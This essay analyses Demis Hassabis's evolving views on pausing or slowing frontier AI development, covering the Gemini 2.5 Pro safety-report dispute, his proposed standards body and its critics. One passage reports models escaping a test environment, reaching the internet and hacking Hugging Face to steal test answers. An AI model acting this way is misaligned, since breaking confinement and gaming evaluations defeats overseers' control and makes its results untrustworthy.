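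But LeCun also made a prediction about effects, and a denial of bad motives does not answer it, because sincere people can ask for rules that happen to suit them. Hassabis thinks there is no good answer to what would stop bad actors from obtaining an open model and repurposing it. If governments acted on that worry, they would restrict Meta's way of releasing models much more than Google's. Hassabis told Patel that he had no answers on how to control access, and that society had to weigh the benefits of openness against the risks.

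Hassabis's two decisions in 2023 fit the capture theory, but they also fit a sincere concern about AI risk. An executive who wanted a reputation for caution without giving anything up would sign a sentence with no demands in it and refuse to sign a request to stop. So would one who thought that the risk was real and the pause useless. His lab's conduct when keeping a safety promise required a sacrifice is more revealing.

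### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies that signed agreed to test their models for serious risks before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate". They also agreed to be open about the testing, including any part that governments and other outsiders played in it.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. She said a model card, the document in which Google usually reports such tests, would follow at the production launch. Days earlier, however, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds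 of millions of free users. Fortune (2025) pointed out on 9 April that the company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on major new models.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document describing specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned external testers without naming them.

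PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis on 29 August with the support of 60 parliamentarians. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, the Bishop of Oxford, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Hassabis's company of "a troubling breach of trust" and asked it to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers and the dates of their work.

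Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The company told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also admitted that it had given the institute access only after the release.

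The late access looks bad but was not clearly a breach, because the companies had promised outside testing only "as appropriate". PauseAI drew a similar distinction in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* (2025), which accuses Google of violating the spirit of the testing commitment and explicitly violating the disclosure commitment. The disclosure charge is strong. For months Google would not tell journalists who asked whether any government had tested the model, and its defence of the late report depends on calling a model "experimental" when hundreds of millions of people could use it. None of this shows that the model was dangerous. Hassabis ran the lab at the time, but it is unclear how much of the decision was his own.

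Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published the report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late and issued none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI had not published one for Grok 4 by the time of the parliamentarians' letter, more than a month after the model's release. These lapses are what Tegmark's race to the bottom would look like on a small scale. They also give some support to Hassabis's position on the pause letter, because publishing a report on time is far easier for a lab than halting its training, and several labs, including his own, had failed to do even that.

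## His later support for a slower pace

Hassabis had suggested a pause a year before the letter. In March 2022 he told Hannah Fry, the mathematician who hosts DeepMind's podcast, that as AGI came near it might be best to stop pushing the performance of AI systems and study them in minute detail. He said researchers might even "prove things mathematically" about the systems to learn the limits of what they were building. He wanted the world's best scientific minds to help, and mentioned the mathematician Terence Tao.

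He also said he might recognise the moment by an AI system having a truly original idea, producing a new scientific theory that held up, or coming up with its own problem to solve.

So Hassabis was not against pausing as such, but in 2023 he presumably thought it was too early. He did not make clear whether DeepMind would stop alone or every lab would stop together. He later told Mallaby that a unilateral pause was no use, and he offered no plan for arranging a joint one. He was also counting on the signs to appear well before AGI, and on rival labs to agree that they had appeared.

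By February 2025 he was more pessimistic about cooperation. He told Axios at the AI Action Summit in Paris that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's communiqué. Agreeing on rules, he said, "seems to be very difficult for the world to do". This forecast didn't commit him to anything, but it made the idea he had described to Fry look less achievable.

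### Davos, January 2026

On a panel called *The Day After AGI* at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he would like a slightly slower pace than even he was predicting, so that society could get AGI right, but that this would take coordination. Amodei, the other panellist, said he would also prefer Hassabis's longer timeline, but that rivals abroad were building the same technology about as fast and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He proposed that sales of advanced chips to China stop. He said the race would then be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work something out.

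Hassabis gave a more definite answer when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would join. "I think so," he said. He had long hoped that as AGI came near, the best researchers would work together on the last steps in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that more than twenty countries fund jointly. Philosophers, economists and social scientists would also take part. But he said it would not help if one company, one country or even the whole West did this alone.

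This goes further than anything he is known to have said about the letter, because he accepted a coordinated pause in principle. It also fits his worry about a hardware overhang, since the leading researchers would keep working in a joint project while the commercial race stopped, and the frontier would not stand still while everyone else caught up. Keeping outsiders from racing ahead would still require enforcement, and he did not explain how that would work.

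Four months earlier, the hunger strikers outside his office had wanted Hassabis to offer to pause if the other major AI companies did too, which the heads of a few labs could have agreed to. Chang added every country to that condition and asked only whether Hassabis would advocate a pause. Hassabis was therefore giving an opinion about a situation he thought unlikely to arise.

A conditional offer could be worth quite a lot, depending on what the labs want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the labs' collective action problem a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so a promise to stop if the others stop is worthless without enforcement. In the more hopeful case, which game theorists call an assurance game, each lab would rather stop than race if it is sure the others are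 stopping, and public promises plus decent monitoring may be enough.

If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said at Davos, they are in an assurance game with each other. Their investors may not be, and it is much harder to tell whether the Chinese labs are.

### A standards body that could coordinate a slowdown

Other lab leaders were also moving toward support for a slower pace. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. That month Hassabis told an audience at Stanford's business school that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and wanted "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up (Stanford GSB, 2026).

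Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wrote that AGI was probably "only a few short years away" and that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach to a point where AI changes the world beyond recognition. In January he had called Musk's talk of the singularity "very premature", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since "foothills" implies that the singularity is still ahead, but his tone had changed a lot in six months.

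Hassabis thought people could solve the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time and space, but that "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that". As a first step, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal agency's oversight. Industry would pay for most of it. He told Axios that independent members should make up most of the board, and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

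The body would first choose benchmarks and thresholds. Any model that passed them would count as a frontier model, and its developer as a frontier lab, wherever the model came from and whether or not the developer released it openly. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

Frontier labs would then voluntarily hand over each new model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safety guardrails, and signs of deception. The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before a lab could deploy it in the American market.

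Hassabis mentions a slowdown in part of one sentence near the end. He wrote that if the situation became serious enough, the regime could tighten, up to and including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Semafor interpreted this as a call for a possible mandated pause. That overstates his proposal, because he proposed making the release test compulsory but did not write that a slowdown would be.

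He also didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, on what evidence, or how long it would last. The pause letter had at least named GPT-4 as the limit and six months as the minimum. But there was no institution to run that pause, whereas Hassabis proposed one with expert staff, money and access to the models. Such an institution might also help with competition law. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who supports having the option to slow down, lists antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination, and rival companies that privately agreed to hold back their products could well be breaking them. An agreement made through a body under federal oversight would be safer.

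The biggest change from his case against the letter is that he no longer requires China to take part from the start. Under his July plan, the United States would go first, and he hoped other countries would follow. A Chinese lab that wanted American customers would have to take the test, but one that sold only at home could ignore both the test and any slowdown. He seems to have decided that an imperfect start was better than waiting for a world agreement. A supporter of the pause letter could have made much the same argument to him in 2023.

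### What his critics found missing

Much of the AI industry praised the proposal, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed it and thought everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems. People who expect AI to be catastrophic were less impressed.

Nate Soares was glad that Hassabis had admitted to an "extremely intense" race, but complained that his proposed body would find out whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". That is a little unfair, since the body could keep a dangerous model off the American market and could coordinate a slowdown. But neither step would make the model safe, because the lab would still have it, and so would anyone who stole it.

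Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, asked about a model that a company never releases and uses only to build more powerful AI. Hassabis tied the review to release, so such a model would apparently escape it. This gap matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, because a lab can do all of that work in private. Hassabis himself wrote that the world would need "robust safeguards" for recursively self-improving systems.

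Events supported Tyre's view within a week. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, one of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so Hassabis's standards body would have had no reason to examine it. In principle, the gap looks fairly easy to close by requiring a review before a lab uses a powerful model internally, though the body would then need to know what the labs were training.

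Aaron Scher similarly complained that the body could not verify or enforce a slowdown. Benchmarks measure finished models. Slowing development means limiting models that do not exist yet, which requires monitoring chips, training runs or research staff, and Hassabis gave the proposed body no power to do so. FINRA is also a somewhat misleading model, because American law requires stockbrokers to join it and it can fine or expel them, whereas the new body would begin with voluntary membership. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought the plan was better than nothing but saw a heightened risk that the industry would capture its own regulator.

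Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, rejected the whole approach. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and not give the industry regulatory power. Scher also wants a halt, under a long-term international treaty. Their dispute with Hassabis is mostly about how large the danger is. Hassabis wrote that "even the experts disagree", but didn't say about what. According to Soares, they disagree about the chance of total catastrophe, which some put at about 5 percent and others at 50 percent or more. Someone who accepts the higher estimate would hardly be satisfied with a voluntary test.

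Hassabis concluded that when uncertainty is large and the stakes are this high, "cautious optimism is the sensible and correct strategy". Uncertainty and high stakes are reasons for caution, but it is hard to see how they support optimism.

He does not appear to have answered these critics publicly. The best reply on his behalf is probably that a slowdown needs trained inspectors, legal authority and working relations with every lab, and that a testing body is a politically realistic way to build all three. The strength of that reply depends on how much time there is to build them.

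### Pacing the Frontier

Two weeks after the essay, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI progress might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one.

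The request overlaps with Hassabis's essay, but the signatories were firmer on two points. They wanted an international effort from the start and were concerned with the automation of AI research, which his release test would mostly miss.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signatories from Google DeepMind included Shane Legg, chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, who had signed the pause letter in 2023, also signed. Kenton wrote that "the option to buy time" would allow more progress on overseeing AI systems, a problem he considers tractable. Danny Sawyer, another Google researcher, thought that careless pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather people planned it before a crisis than during one.

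Hassabis is not among the 867 named signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, which recorded 1,134 signatories in total. Legg was not on that list either. By the time the total had reached 1,386, Legg was fifth, but Hassabis was still not among the top twenty names, where a lab's chief executive would normally appear. He could in theory have signed anonymously, but an anonymous signature from him would have been pointless.

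His reasons for not signing are unknown. Running a lab did not rule it out, since Amodei runs one and signed. He does not seem to have disagreed with the request, since Chan's comment on the statement named him among the prominent leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. He may have thought that his essay already covered the request. But his name would have helped, judging by his own account of why the extinction statement worked.

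Google's support was also weaker than its rivals'. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement as companies, and mentioned no endorsement from Google. He also reproduced a rough count by Andrew Trask, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, which found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's, and 1.9 percent of those at Google's AI lab.

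### From chief executive to chair

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August, eight days after the statement. When he signed the July essay, he could send Google DeepMind's next model to a standards body or order a training run to stop, though Pichai could overrule him. In his new posts he can only recommend such steps.

This changes how much his answer to Chang matters. She had asked only whether he would advocate a pause, and he can still do that, perhaps more freely than before. But if the other labs now offered to stop, his successor and Pichai would have to agree, and neither is bound by what he said at Davos.

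In September he, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which studies the consequences of AGI. It has republished his July essay, so he evidently still stands by it. One of its first essays, by Dragan and her colleague Rohin Shah, is about keeping the reasoning of AI models readable to humans. They criticised OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a worrying decline in readability and thought regulation could help, because competition weakens a company's incentive to be transparent. But they did not ask for a slower pace. They thought labs could go on building more capable models as long as they designed transparency in, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report.

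Legg went a bit further in the same report, saying the industry could not let capabilities get ahead of safety. Amodei had recently suggested slowing the release of frontier models without fully halting research, and Legg thought this worth considering, though the labs would have to discuss how to do it.

### Less time and a warning about bad rules

Meanwhile, Hassabis came to expect AGI sooner. In June 2026 he expected it in three to five years. In October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was two to three years away and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). His range had moved from between mid-2029 and mid-2031 to between late 2028 and late 2029.

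Hassabis's demanding test for AGI, which he calls the "Einstein Test", is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. A system that passed would also give the clearest possible example of the sign he described to Fry, a new scientific theory that holds up. On that test, the sign to pause would come at the same time as AGI, too late for a pause meant to take place before it.

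In the same interview he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala thought this was hard to reconcile with Hassabis's warning in Dublin the week before that the industry was heading for a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) has a fuller version of the interview. In it he added that it was not enough to talk about risks without offering workable solutions, and that he spent a lot of time thinking about them.

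The two remarks are consistent if he was objecting to hasty legislation. He had designed the July plan to avoid that by letting experts prove the tests before the law required them, but this takes time. Even if the body had opened at the end of 2026, as he wanted, by his own forecast it would have had 22 to 34 months to hire its experts, prove its tests, get Congress or an agency to make them compulsory, and win over other countries. Any slowdown would have to start before that period ended to be of much use.
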